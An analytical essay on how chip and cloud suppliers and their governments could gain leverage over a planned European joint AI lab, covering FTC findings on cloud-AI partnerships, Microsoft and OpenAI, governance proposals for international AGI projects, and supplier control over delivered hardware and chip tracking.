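Software can shape a lab's research even if the vendor never asks for anything. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that some research ideas win over better ones because they suit the available hardware and software. A lab with AMD's MI430X, which is strong in high-precision arithmetic, would lean towards simulation. The director would have a sensible reason to turn down each proposal that ran badly on the machine, but after ten years the chip's design might have shaped the research programme more than the advisory committee had.

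Whether this is capture is debatable, because AMD might never have made a choice about the lab. The word fits better if AMD knows the lab can't leave and starts to decide, based on its own plans, which of the lab's methods the next chip will support.

In a shortage, the supplier can't fill every order on time, so it chooses which customers wait. If the contract gives only estimated delivery dates, the supplier can favour one customer without breaching its contract with another. The lab will find it hard to prove that the supplier moved it down the queue, because it can't see the other orders. A shortage also makes hold-up worse, because the lab has to wait longer for a second vendor's chips even if its software is portable. Suppose the €150 million cost of delay in the invented example covers six months. If the second vendor's deliveries slip by another six months, the delay costs €300 million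 and the first vendor's ceiling rises to €1.5 billion.

### What cloud companies obtained from AI developers

The evidence is better on the other channels, which are computing time, seconded engineers and rights of consultation. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition and consumer-protection agency, ordered five companies to hand over documents on three partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), gives publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic, and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic.

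Much of that money returned to the investors. Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, and OpenAI committed "billions" to Microsoft's. FTC staff call this circular spending. It lowers the investor's risk, as one cloud company noted internally, because the investor can resell the machines or use them itself if the developer fails. Cen and colleagues, who mapped the AI supply chain, say such loops can be a sign of a healthy industry or of market concentration.

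A supplier that donates computing time to a joint lab can value the hours at its list price, although they cost it much less, and the lab's researchers will write their code for the machines they can use for free. Marciniak warns that cloud credits may steer universities towards topics that suit the provider's platform and make results harder to reproduce. He bases this on a review of other work and did not measure how often it happens.

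Engineers carry information both ways between AI developers and cloud companies. In at least one of the three partnerships, employees could spend most of their time inside the other company, and one respondent described them as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property. The cloud companies' engineers helped the developers with failures that were holding up their work. The cloud companies also learned a great deal, and one valued its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into the future needs of AI infrastructure. A vendor that knew a joint lab this well could estimate the lab's cost of switching to another vendor almost as accurately as the lab could, and price its next machine accordingly.

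The cloud companies' formal rights were often modest. Amazon and Google reportedly held only non-voting shares in Anthropic. At least one partnership let a cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. At least one developer in effect could not release a new model itself before it was available on its partner's cloud, or keep a much better model for its own customers. This restriction gave the cloud company influence over the timing of releases, even without a vote on the board.

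The study covers only three deals, many of its passages are blacked out, and it often says "at least one" without identifying which. The staff add that the companies used their consultation rights to varying degrees, so the study is better evidence of what the cloud companies could do than of what they did. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the agency's chairman days later, voted to publish the study but objected to the part that discusses possible effects, including higher switching costs. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) advised readers to skip that part or treat it "with tremendous skepticism". His objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the description of the contract terms, which he praised as a source of valuable insights.

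### Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI is the closest example of a lab that gave a supplier of computing power a say in its affairs. It began as a non-profit in 2015, and its charter commits it to benefit humanity. In 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft and made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft then built a supercomputer that only OpenAI could use.

Microsoft's influence showed in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. OpenAI reinstated him within a week. The FTC staff quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that if OpenAI disappeared, his company had "the people", "the compute" and "the data" to continue the work.

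The employees' loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares probably mattered more than anything Microsoft did. But their threat to leave was credible because they could continue their work at Microsoft, which had the computing power and the rights to much of what they had built. A joint lab would face the same threat if one partner supplied its computing power, held a broad licence to its results and already worked alongside its staff. Its directors might then be unable to use some of their powers, even if they formally kept them all.

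Microsoft took a non-voting observer seat on the board afterwards and gave it up in July 2024, under scrutiny from competition authorities. The exclusivity then fell away in stages:

- In January 2025, Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity in place of exclusivity.
- In October 2025, Microsoft gave up that right too. It received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI's restructured company, a licence to its models and products until 2032, and a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of cloud services.
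- In April 2026, the two companies made the licence non-exclusive and agreed that OpenAI could sell its products on any cloud.

OpenAI now offers its leading model through Amazon's cloud as well as Microsoft's, so a lab can leave an exclusive supplier, at least if it has OpenAI's advantages. OpenAI was growing so fast that one supplier could hardly keep up, and other cloud companies were eager for its business. By October 2024, according to The Information, its leaders were complaining that Microsoft was too slow to supply servers. Even so, leaving took about six years and was expensive. A publicly funded research lab would have much less to offer a supplier in exchange for ending an exclusive agreement.

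The comparison with a chipmaker is imperfect because Microsoft was at once OpenAI's investor, cloud provider, distributor and competitor. A company that only sells chips has fewer ways to apply pressure.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

But chipmakers are taking on more of these roles. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the website where most AI researchers share open models and datasets, for $12.93 billion. According to The Next Web's headline, Nvidia "promises to leave it open". Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, a widely used library for running and training models. It maintains versions of its tools for AMD's chips too, and AMD invested in the company in 2023.

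A joint lab that bought AMD accelerators to avoid Nvidia might still publish its models on an Nvidia website and run them with an Nvidia library. Without blocking anyone, Nvidia could release improvements for its own chips first and test the AMD versions later, so that AMD hardware seemed slightly less reliable each year. Nvidia would also see from the site's download records which models researchers were adopting, and perhaps what hardware they would soon want.

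So far this is only a fear. The main libraries have open-source licences, so anyone can copy the code and maintain a separate version, though AMD would have to pay for the work. Many programmers had similar fears when Microsoft bought GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, in 2018. GitHub stayed open to Microsoft's rivals, and Microsoft made money by building products on top of it. Nvidia could reasonably make the same choice, since researchers would leave the site if Nvidia treated them badly.

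### What AMD gains from its role in EFAI

AMD's formal position at EFAI is much weaker than Microsoft's was at OpenAI. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* mentions no seat, veto or purchase commitment for any partner. The announced members of the advisory committee include researchers from ETH Zurich, the Max Planck institutes and the École normale supérieure. Several points that decided how much influence the American cloud companies had are still open at EFAI.

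| Channel | What the founders have announced | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The public consortium will be the lab's shareholder | Who may invest in companies spun out of the lab |
| Seats and consultation | Advisers serve in a personal capacity | Whether partners get advance notice or a right to comment |
| Computing time | Private partners will provide some | Which chips, on whose machines, and with what conditions |
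| Engineers | Partners will give engineering help | Where the engineers work, and what they may take back |
| Results | The lab aims at open science | Licences for results, models and weights |

The money matters more than the table suggests. If AMD provides a large share of the private partners' €800 million, as Super Express's *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI* implies, the lab could lose much of its budget when the five-year pledge ends. Even without a threat from AMD, the lab's managers might hesitate to choose Nvidia for a large machine in the year before the pledge is due for renewal.

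AMD's influence may also come from outside EFAI. LUMI-AI in Finland will run on AMD accelerators and processors, and AMD is supplying Alice Recoque, which should be France's first exascale computer (one capable of a billion billion calculations a second). IT-Online reports that AMD plans to give French researchers, developers and start-ups hardware, software and training, and to set up a centre of excellence around Alice Recoque. In an earlier letter of intent, announced by AMD (2025), the company and France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, committed to work together on future AI computing systems. EFAI will presumably recruit many people who trained on these machines, and they will bring AMD code and contacts with them, whatever the lab's statutes require.

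Nvidia is courting the same governments, which gives the lab some protection against capture. Germany announced a cooperation with Nvidia on 19 October 2026, six weeks before EFAI's launch. The sum is reportedly in the hundreds of millions of euros (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026, *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*). The largest public AI machines in Germany and Italy already use Nvidia chips. If EFAI's members contribute hours on all of these machines, its researchers will have to write code for both vendors' chips from the start. That will be a nuisance, but it will also make it easier to switch vendors.

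The European AI Forum (2026), which says it represents more than 3,000 AI companies, wants firmer protection and has asked for safeguards on non-EU firms in the consortia that will build the planned AI gigafactories. Its letter predates EFAI and isn't about it, and the Forum's members would gain if foreign competitors were kept out. The letter shows that the fear of capture is common in the European industry, but it isn't evidence that AMD has sought control of anything.

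Based on public information, AMD has bought a good position from which to gain leverage later, but nobody has shown that it has used that position. The lab's statutes and first large hardware purchase will be much better evidence of its intentions than the founding announcement.

### What a supplier loses by abusing a famous customer

Many people think the suppliers have too much to lose by exploiting the lab. A joint lab backed by seven governments is a prestigious customer, and a vendor that took advantage of it would alarm other public buyers. Klein himself made the economic version of this argument in 1981, when he and Keith Leffler showed that a firm will keep an unenforceable promise as long as its future profits from being trusted exceed the gain from breaking the promise once.

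Chipmakers certainly pay for prestige. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for almost nothing if OpenAI installed enough AMD chips and AMD's share price rose far enough. AMD was paying a customer to be seen using its products. Its pledge to EFAI looks like a much smaller bet of the same kind. Even if AMD provided the whole €800 million, it would spend €160 million a year, or about half a percent of its 2025 revenue.

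A rough calculation shows how far concern for its reputation might restrain a vendor. Suppose the chipmaker receives half of the €387.8 million contract for LUMI-AI and keeps half of that as gross profit, or about €97 million. A vendor that took the full €350 million in the invented example would have to lose about four such contracts before the lost profit outweighed the gain. A few public buyers could plausibly cause that much loss, but only if they acted together and had another supplier to turn to. AMD, as a challenger, should fear this more than Nvidia. CERN is about as prestigious as a public laboratory can be, yet its dispute with Microsoft over licence fees suggests that a customer's prestige may do little to restrain a dominant seller.

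Reputation also deters only conduct that other customers can see. They would notice a sudden price rise or a cancelled order, but would be much less likely to notice that one lab's chips always arrived a little late, or that its directors had stopped proposing work that didn't suit the vendor's hardware. The directors themselves might not think they had anything to complain about.

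## The views that dependence is tolerable, or useful

Many people accept that suppliers and their governments have power over a joint lab but still think the lab should keep buying from them. Some believe independence would cost more than it is worth and members should bargain for better terms instead. Others would write the suppliers' power into the lab's charter, because a government that can cut off the lab's chips might also be able to prevent another member from seizing the lab.

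### Importing on negotiated terms

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thinks that "middle powers", the larger economies other than the United States and China, need the best AI models but can't build them. He thinks they should import them under long-term agreements that their governments negotiate with American developers. A country would help provide data centres in return for guaranteed access to models, an exchange he calls "compute for access". Leicht has also worked on this trade from the seller's side, co-writing a report on how Washington could promote such exports.

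Leicht separates three risks, because a remedy for one may not help with another. The mildest is price gouging, which a country can limit by keeping several vendors in competition. The second is throttling, where a supplier in a shortage keeps computing power for its own training runs or its home market and blames technical problems. He thinks this is very hard to avoid because nobody can stockpile AI capability, but that using several providers and having some domestic capacity would help. The worst risk is a complete cut-off. To prepare for one, he would keep some secure national infrastructure for security work, and perhaps a weaker developer such as Mistral as a fallback shared among allies. He wouldn't run a whole economy on such a system in peacetime, because the expense would ruin the country before any emergency. A lab that owns its chips is less exposed to a cut-off than a country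 that rents models, provided nobody can disable the chips remotely.

Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, describes a more committed version, in which a country deliberately aligns itself with one superpower's technology. Its example is the United Arab Emirates, which used its capital and energy as bargaining chips and gave up hopes of full independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI and large investments in data centres. Chatham House recommends "informed dependence", in which a country gets access guarantees and the grounds for suspending them in writing, keeps enough engineers of its own to judge what it is buying, and uses its assets to win concessions when it commits. The last recommendation fits Williamson's point that a buyer's position is strongest before it signs.

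Chatham House says alignment is still "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able" to provide access, and treats it as an alternative to pooling resources with other middle powers. A lab like EFAI would combine the two, since its members would share the laboratory but rely on American accelerators. They could at least ask for their guarantees together.

### The price of a European cloud

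The case for managed dependence assumes that no full alternative exists. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American think tank generally wary of regulation, set out evidence for this in May 2026, shortly before the European Commission was due to propose a law on cloud computing and AI. Twenty-five European cloud executives had asked for rules that would reserve part of public purchasing for European providers and exclude companies exposed to foreign law. ICLE's *Build AI, Don't Block Access* objects that Europe has few providers fit for the hardest work. Only three companies with headquarters in the EU reach the top three tiers of the consultancy SemiAnalysis's ranking of firms that rent out AI clusters. One of them, Nebius, came out of the break-up of the Russian company Yandex.

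According to SemiAnalysis, training a large language model costs about 15% more on a cluster one tier down at the same hourly price, because failures, restarts and debugging waste more of the paid time. An H100 cost $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract in March 2026. At that price, the 100 million GPU-hours that EFAI's members are considering would cost $235 million a year, and

$235 million × 15% ≈ $35 million.

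That is a serious expense for a public lab, but some governments might pay it to keep their cloud provider outside American ownership. ICLE expects the lost engineering time, perhaps months on a large project, to do more harm. For running finished models, the difference between the two tiers is under 1%.

These figures give the price of changing cloud companies, not chips. A lab that moved from Microsoft to Nebius would still run on Nvidia hardware. It might not fully escape foreign law either. In 2024 a court in Ontario upheld an order for the French company OVHcloud to hand over subscriber data stored in France, Britain and Australia, and OVHcloud's appeal was still undecided in early 2026. The case shows that European ownership doesn't guarantee protection from foreign data orders, though one case can't show how common such orders are.

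ICLE's evidence on chips is stronger. The newest accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Meta all depend on the same generation of TSMC's manufacturing, called N3. SemiAnalysis expects AI to take about 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, and TSMC can't add much capacity until it builds new cleanrooms, which takes years. So the premise is about right for a lab that opens in 2027, but less secure for one meant to last twenty years. A lab could also bargain better if leaving a supplier cost less, even without a full alternative.

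### Money that could have paid for research

A second premise is that the money members spend on autonomy would otherwise fund research. Leicht makes this case on political as well as financial grounds. He argues that a government that has put a few hundred million into a national AI developer will be reluctant to admit failure and will wait another year or two, and that it may meanwhile push its ministries and companies to use the weaker product. His example is the French civil service's own video-call software, which he says officials struggle to log into before they give up and use the phone.

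This is a fair warning, but some spending supports both research and independence. Researchers can run experiments on a public supercomputer regardless of who supplied it, and portable software helps both researchers and the people negotiating the next contract. A parliament that votes money for European independence also might not vote the same sum for research on American clouds.

Leicht's argument is a stronger objection to the joint lab itself than to its plans for a second supplier. He accepts a search for new methods, such as EFAI's, as part of a broad portfolio but considers it a long shot, because an American company with far more computing power would probably find any new method first. If he is right, the members should worry more about whether to build the lab than about who sells them chips.

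### Whether suppliers need this customer

The last premise is that the dependence is mutual. Chip companies want foreign revenue, and their factories need foreign machines and materials. Leicht argued that a complete cut-off would destroy the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time.

That is plausible if all of Europe is cut off, but much less so for one lab during a shortage. ICLE reports that by spring 2026 customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to come online until August or September, and that AI developers were signing four- or five-year contracts for 50 to 100 megawatts at a time. A supplier that dropped EFAI could resell the chips almost at once. The premise is therefore a better argument for bargaining as a large bloc, which Leicht also recommends, than for confidence in any single lab's position.

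The argument that mutual dependence deters a cutoff also assumes that the government able to impose one will consider the other side and weigh the cost to itself. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut off Fable 5, then the leading AI model, over a domestic cybersecurity concern. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, wrote within days that officials had not targeted the allies who lost access, or even seriously considered them.

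### Leicht's $500 billion answer

Leicht then worked out what real independence in frontier models would take. He put it at roughly $500 billion over four years, from a coalition built around the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be welcome, but he doubts they would reliably defy Washington. He warns that his figures may be well off, though he is fairly confident of their order of magnitude. The main items are:

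- $275–300 billion for 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and the data centres to hold them;
- $80 billion to keep voters, host regions and industry on side;
- $65 billion for staff, including compensation for the shares they would give up by leaving American labs;
- $25 billion to buy up existing AI companies, and as much again to rent computing power until the new sites open.

Three million chips is about 260 times the pool that EFAI's members are studying.

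Even this project would buy American accelerators. Leicht calls that the hard part, since Washington could hardly restrict access to American models and then let an allied project buy the chips to replicate them. His solution is a "coercion shield". If the United States stopped the chip sales, the coalition would withhold lithography machines, raw materials and perhaps memory. Nvidia needs those inputs, so it would lobby for the sales to resume. He admits this is a highly risky bet. The members would therefore spend half a trillion dollars and still depend on American hardware, as they would in the Blueprint's partnership.

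He also rejects half measures. If Washington cuts off access to the best models, a developer some months behind the frontier can no longer see what it is supposed to copy. If Washington doesn't, importing the models is cheaper. This argument is persuasive for models but not for chips. A lab with two years of working hardware and a partly tested second vendor is better off in a dispute than a lab with neither, even if both still depend on American companies.

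Leicht doesn't expect any government to launch such a project, and he ends by again recommending access deals and American investment. The cut-off seems to have made him less confident in managed dependence without changing his advice.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill is more afraid that one country will control superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. His note for the research organisation Forethought, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), proposes a project modelled on Intelsat. Members would agree to train frontier models only through the project, or with its approval and oversight. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the development. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, so its numbers are best read as a worked example.

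MacAskill proposes nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which he includes because their place in the chip supply chain gives them "hard power". Taiwan could join later, but he hopes that leaving it out of the founding group would make it easier for China to join.

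Under MacAskill's proposal, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that keep to the rules, whether or not they are members. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would vote. Half of the data centres would be on American soil and half in other founding states. MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he thinks it would refuse anything less, and because the likely alternative is American control with no partners.

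Two technical measures would guard against what he calls defection, such as the United States taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. Every data centre would have kill switches that the leaders of all the founding members could access. The project would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, if that proves feasible.

### What Washington could decide alone

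Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of votes, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

| Decision | Requirement | American position |
|---|---|---|
| Anything not listed as major, such as which chips to buy | Over half of the votes | Can decide alone |
| Choice of AI company, limits on the model's goals, deployment, release of weights, exclusion of a would-be member, treaty changes | Two-thirds of the votes and six founders | Can block, can't decide alone |
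| Decrypting the weights | Six founders | Can neither decide nor block alone |

To pass a major decision, the United States would need another 14.7% of the votes. The eight other founders hold 15%, which is just enough if they all agree. If one of them refused, the United States would need votes from later members. Any four founders could block a major decision, so the four chip-supply states (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) could stop the release of a model if they voted together, despite their small share of the equity.

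The draft treaty in the note's appendix is weaker. It requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but leaves out the agreement of six founders, and this matters because companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% on offer, only 77% of the equity would vote, and the United States would have

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%

of the votes, which is over two-thirds. Washington could then take every major decision alone. The treaty's authors could close this gap by restoring the founders' rule. They would also have to add the kill switches, which are missing from the draft too.

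Neither list of major decisions includes chip purchasing, so the American majority could pick the vendor, sign a ten-year contract and commit the project to one software stack, and the other members could only object. The charter would give Washington this control, so it would not be capture as defined earlier. MacAskill's design turns much of the supplier state's leverage into votes, so partners would at least know in advance what they had conceded.

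### Chips as a reason to stay in

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a similar project without the voting rules. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, borrows from the nuclear treaties, under which states export nuclear material only to countries that accept inspection. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", members would not export large quantities of advanced AI chips to a state unless an international agency had found its AI safeguards adequate. He thinks a small group of countries could run the agreement, because the essential companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would begin with a register of chips, then add audits of who holds them, then security features on the chips, and finally refusals to sell.

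Alongside the agreement, the United States would lead a joint project with allies and companies. Chipmakers would sell their newest products to the project first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else for a set period. Private developers would then have to join the project or use older chips. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and consult its allies without giving them formal rights, much as in the F-35 fighter programme. The main clusters would be in the United States. Allies could protect themselves by complaining and, ultimately, by leaving with their money, staff and supplies.

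The two parts of the plan conflict here. If chipmakers sell only to the project, an ally that leaves loses access to new chips. The Netherlands or South Korea might still leave, since the project needs ASML's machines and Korean memory. Leaving would be much harder for Canada or France. Belfield also doubts that East Asian allies could act independently while they rely on American protection against China.

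In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, proposed using chips to support a wider agreement, without a joint lab. Members would regulate dangerous AI at home, share the benefits of AI with poorer countries and keep outsiders from undercutting the rules. A member that broke its commitments could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and cloud computing. O'Keefe recognized that this would give the strongest members a lot of power, and he suggested formal procedures to check their "unilateral impulses".

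He also thought the scheme would probably work best if private companies did most of the development, because governments may be reluctant to police their own projects. The scheme would be harder to apply to a joint lab owned by governments, because if the lab broke a safety rule, the states responsible for punishing it might be the same ones that had ordered the work.

### Stopping a host that defects

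Leverage over the chip supply can restrain a host government only if someone other than that government holds it. In MacAskill's design, the United States hosts half of the machines and is also home to the companies that design the chips. The other founders have leverage earlier in the supply chain, in lithography, memory and materials, but using it would slow production for everyone, including themselves. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the finished processors, would not be a founder.

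The holders would also have to act in time. Suppose the host seizes the data centres just as the project reaches AGI, and the other founders stop all supplies the same day. The host would still have every chip already installed. If the embargo left it with half the computing power it would otherwise have had a year later, that loss would hardly matter in a scenario MacAskill considers, in which AI software becomes 100,000 times more efficient within a year. An embargo would work better against a slow breach, such as a host skipping agreed safety tests year after year, because advanced chips are hard to stockpile, as Belfield points out.

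The kill switches are meant for the fast case. They would have to keep working in a building that the host's soldiers could occupy, and the host would have had years to study them. Belfield describes a different mechanism, in which the chips won't start a large training run until every party has approved it cryptographically. This seems safer if engineers can make it reliable, because a host that seized the machines would still need the other members' approval to start another large run. But each member could then veto the lab's everyday work.

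MacAskill doesn't specify whether one founding country could use a kill switch alone. If one could, any of the nine governments might threaten to halt an expensive training run to win a dispute over tariffs. If several had to agree, the host country would need only a few loyal partners to keep the machines running.

US policy suggests how easily a safeguard can serve the interests of the country that holds it. The "AI diffusion rule", issued in the last days of the Biden administration, divided the world into three groups for access to advanced chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), only a small set of close allies would have faced almost no restrictions. ICLE notes that several EU members were in the middle group, with a cap on their purchases, until the Trump administration rescinded the rule. Leicht, who favours American technology, writes that Washington has since become more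 interested in using technology deals to win concessions on other matters. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the government keep its lead by promoting useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce demand for "sovereign frontier compute", and by making sure that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not overtake the United States in computing power.

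EFAI's host and its main supplier are different states, as the safeguard argument requires. An American refusal to sell chips could in principle restrain a French or German government that tried to take over the laboratory. But the United States isn't a member, so the other member governments would have no vote on when or why it refused.

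## What a supplier can do to hardware already delivered

If the United States stopped selling chips to a joint lab, the lab would still have the chips it had already installed. It could keep using them for weeks or years, depending on who owns the machines and what the machines still need from the supplier.

### Rented machines and owned ones

A cloud provider can shut out a customer within hours, because the customer reaches the machines only through the provider's own login system. The lab would lose more than computing time. Its training data, code and checkpoints (the saved states from which an interrupted training run can resume) would often be in the same account, and it couldn't count on copying them out after a warning. A petabyte of data, a plausible amount for a lab that trains on video, is 8 million gigabits. Over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second, copying it would take

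8,000,000 ÷ 10 = 800,000 seconds ≈ 9 days.

A lab that rents its machines therefore needs an up-to-date copy of its work stored elsewhere before any dispute starts, so that it can resume on other machines if it finds them.

A supplier that has sold a machine can't cut off access to it by closing an account, as a cloud provider can. AMD doesn't run the data centre in Kajaani, and if it fell out with the lab, the accelerators there would presumably keep working. AMD could only withhold things the machines will need later. The times in the table are rough estimates that assume the chips contain no hidden off switch.

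| Lever | When it hurts | Who controls it | What the lab can do in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a rented account | Within hours | The cloud provider, or a government that can give it orders | Keep current copies elsewhere; run long jobs on owned machines |
| Ending software licences | Weeks to months, usually at renewal | The chip designer and other software firms | Buy licences that don't expire; prefer open-source tools |
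| Withholding patches, drivers and firmware | Weeks to months | The chip designer; the server maker for some firmware | Keep tested versions; employ engineers who can repair open code |
| Withholding spare parts and repair | Months to years | The chip designer and the main contractor | Buy spares with the machine; train technicians |
| Refusing the next generation of chips | At the next purchase | The chip designer and its government | Keep code portable; order early |

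The November 2026 rule also creates legal leverage over chips already installed. Data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to the National Law Review.

### Software after support ends

An installed driver keeps working after the vendor stops supporting it, but some paid software doesn't. Nvidia's product for dividing a chip among virtual machines, for example, slows any virtual machine that can't get a licence from a server. Customers can run that server themselves, though, and a lab that runs large training jobs directly on the hardware wouldn't normally need the product.

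Missing security patches would be a bigger problem for a shared lab than for a private one. Researchers from seven countries would log in over the internet, and each newly published flaw in an old driver would make that riskier. The managers could take the cluster off the internet, but then most of the researchers would have to travel to it.

Ordinary faults also need software fixes. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributed 46% of maintenance tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs to the software stack and 41% to hardware. A lab that leaves its software unchanged can keep using its existing workarounds, so a cut-off in a machine's third year should hurt less than one in its first months.

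New hardware is much worse in this respect. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of more than 1,600 "early-life" accelerators from an unnamed vendor that at first had about 5.5 disruptions a day, many of them without a clear error code. The team also found numerical errors in the software stack, including wrong gradients (the quantities that determine how training adjusts a model) from a vendor-specific component. One such bug took four days to diagnose.

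A supplier can also leave delivered chips slower than they could be by withholding software improvements. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that AMD's library for exchanging data between chips was half as fast as Nvidia's on Meta's workloads until engineers brought it within 10–15% of Nvidia's speed. A lab cut off before that work would have been left with the slow version unless its own staff could improve it. AMD's code is open, so they could try, but they would have much less to work with if the library were closed.

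Firmware, the software built into a chip and its board, is the hardest part to replace. Accelerators generally accept only versions that the vendor has signed cryptographically, so the lab can't write its own. A government could in principle order a vendor to sign and send out a harmful update. The lab has some protection if it decides when to install updates and tests them on a few machines first.

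### The accusation against the H20

A harmful update would work only if the lab installed it. Some people suspect that the chips already contain a kill switch that a supplier could use without the lab installing anything.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained technology to track their location and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied the claim within a week, in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

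Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's GPUs have none of these and never should. Nvidia argues that hackers would eventually gain control of any built-in switch. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

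The regulator based its accusation on what American experts had supposedly said, and published no examination of the chip with it. Those experts may only have been discussing proposals, since members of Congress had introduced a bill on chip tracking that May. Nvidia has an interest in denying the accusation, but it also has a strong reason to tell the truth, because it could lose most of its foreign government customers if anyone found a single hidden switch. A lab can't settle the matter by inspection, because it would have to prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains no such switch. On the public evidence, a kill switch in today's accelerators is possible but unlikely.

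The denial is also narrower than its title suggests, because it concerns controls built into the hardware, which Nvidia distinguishes from "optional software features, controlled by the user". A vendor could keep that promise and still make monitoring software a condition of sale.

### Chips that report where they are

Nvidia has since moved some way in that direction. In December 2025 it introduced software for monitoring large numbers of GPUs, which it called "opt-in". By November 2026, cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks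 on overseas AI chips* (2026) links the timing to Chief Executive Jensen Huang's upcoming appearance before Congress.

The software lets Nvidia confirm a chip's identity and location when BIS inspects a site. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. Nvidia will also send people to check on shipments after they arrive. The company hasn't disclosed what happens to a customer that refuses.

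A public lab with its own machines is probably not a neocloud. But if it rented from Nebius to avoid the American hyperscalers, it would presumably be using chips that Nvidia monitors for the US government.

The method most often proposed for locating a chip relies on the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long it takes to reply with cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 6 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. If the landmark is in Helsinki, the chip could be in Kajaani, Finland, or St Petersburg, Russia. A round trip of 2 milliseconds from a second landmark in Oulu would put the chip within 200 kilometres of Oulu and rule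 out St Petersburg.

The leverage from this kind of location check would come from how Nvidia or BIS responded to a failed or refused check, such as by ending support or holding back the next delivery. The check itself doesn't stop a chip from working, and a lab that kept its accelerators in Finland would pass every time and might hardly notice.

Congress is close to requiring all American designers of advanced AI chips, including AMD, to adopt some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*), and by November the Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include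 it in the final text. Congress still has to pass the bill, which it has done every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. None of these reports mentions a requirement for remote disabling. However, the Act would also have the department study further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorised transfer, and that study could well lead to stronger proposals.

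Another bill in the same package, the Match Act, would restrict the servicing of machines that are already installed. An earlier version would have barred companies such as ASML from maintaining restricted chipmaking tools in China. The version now going forward would let them do so with American permission, Eastland reports. The bill covers only chipmaking tools in China, but Congress could place similar limits on servicing accelerators anywhere.

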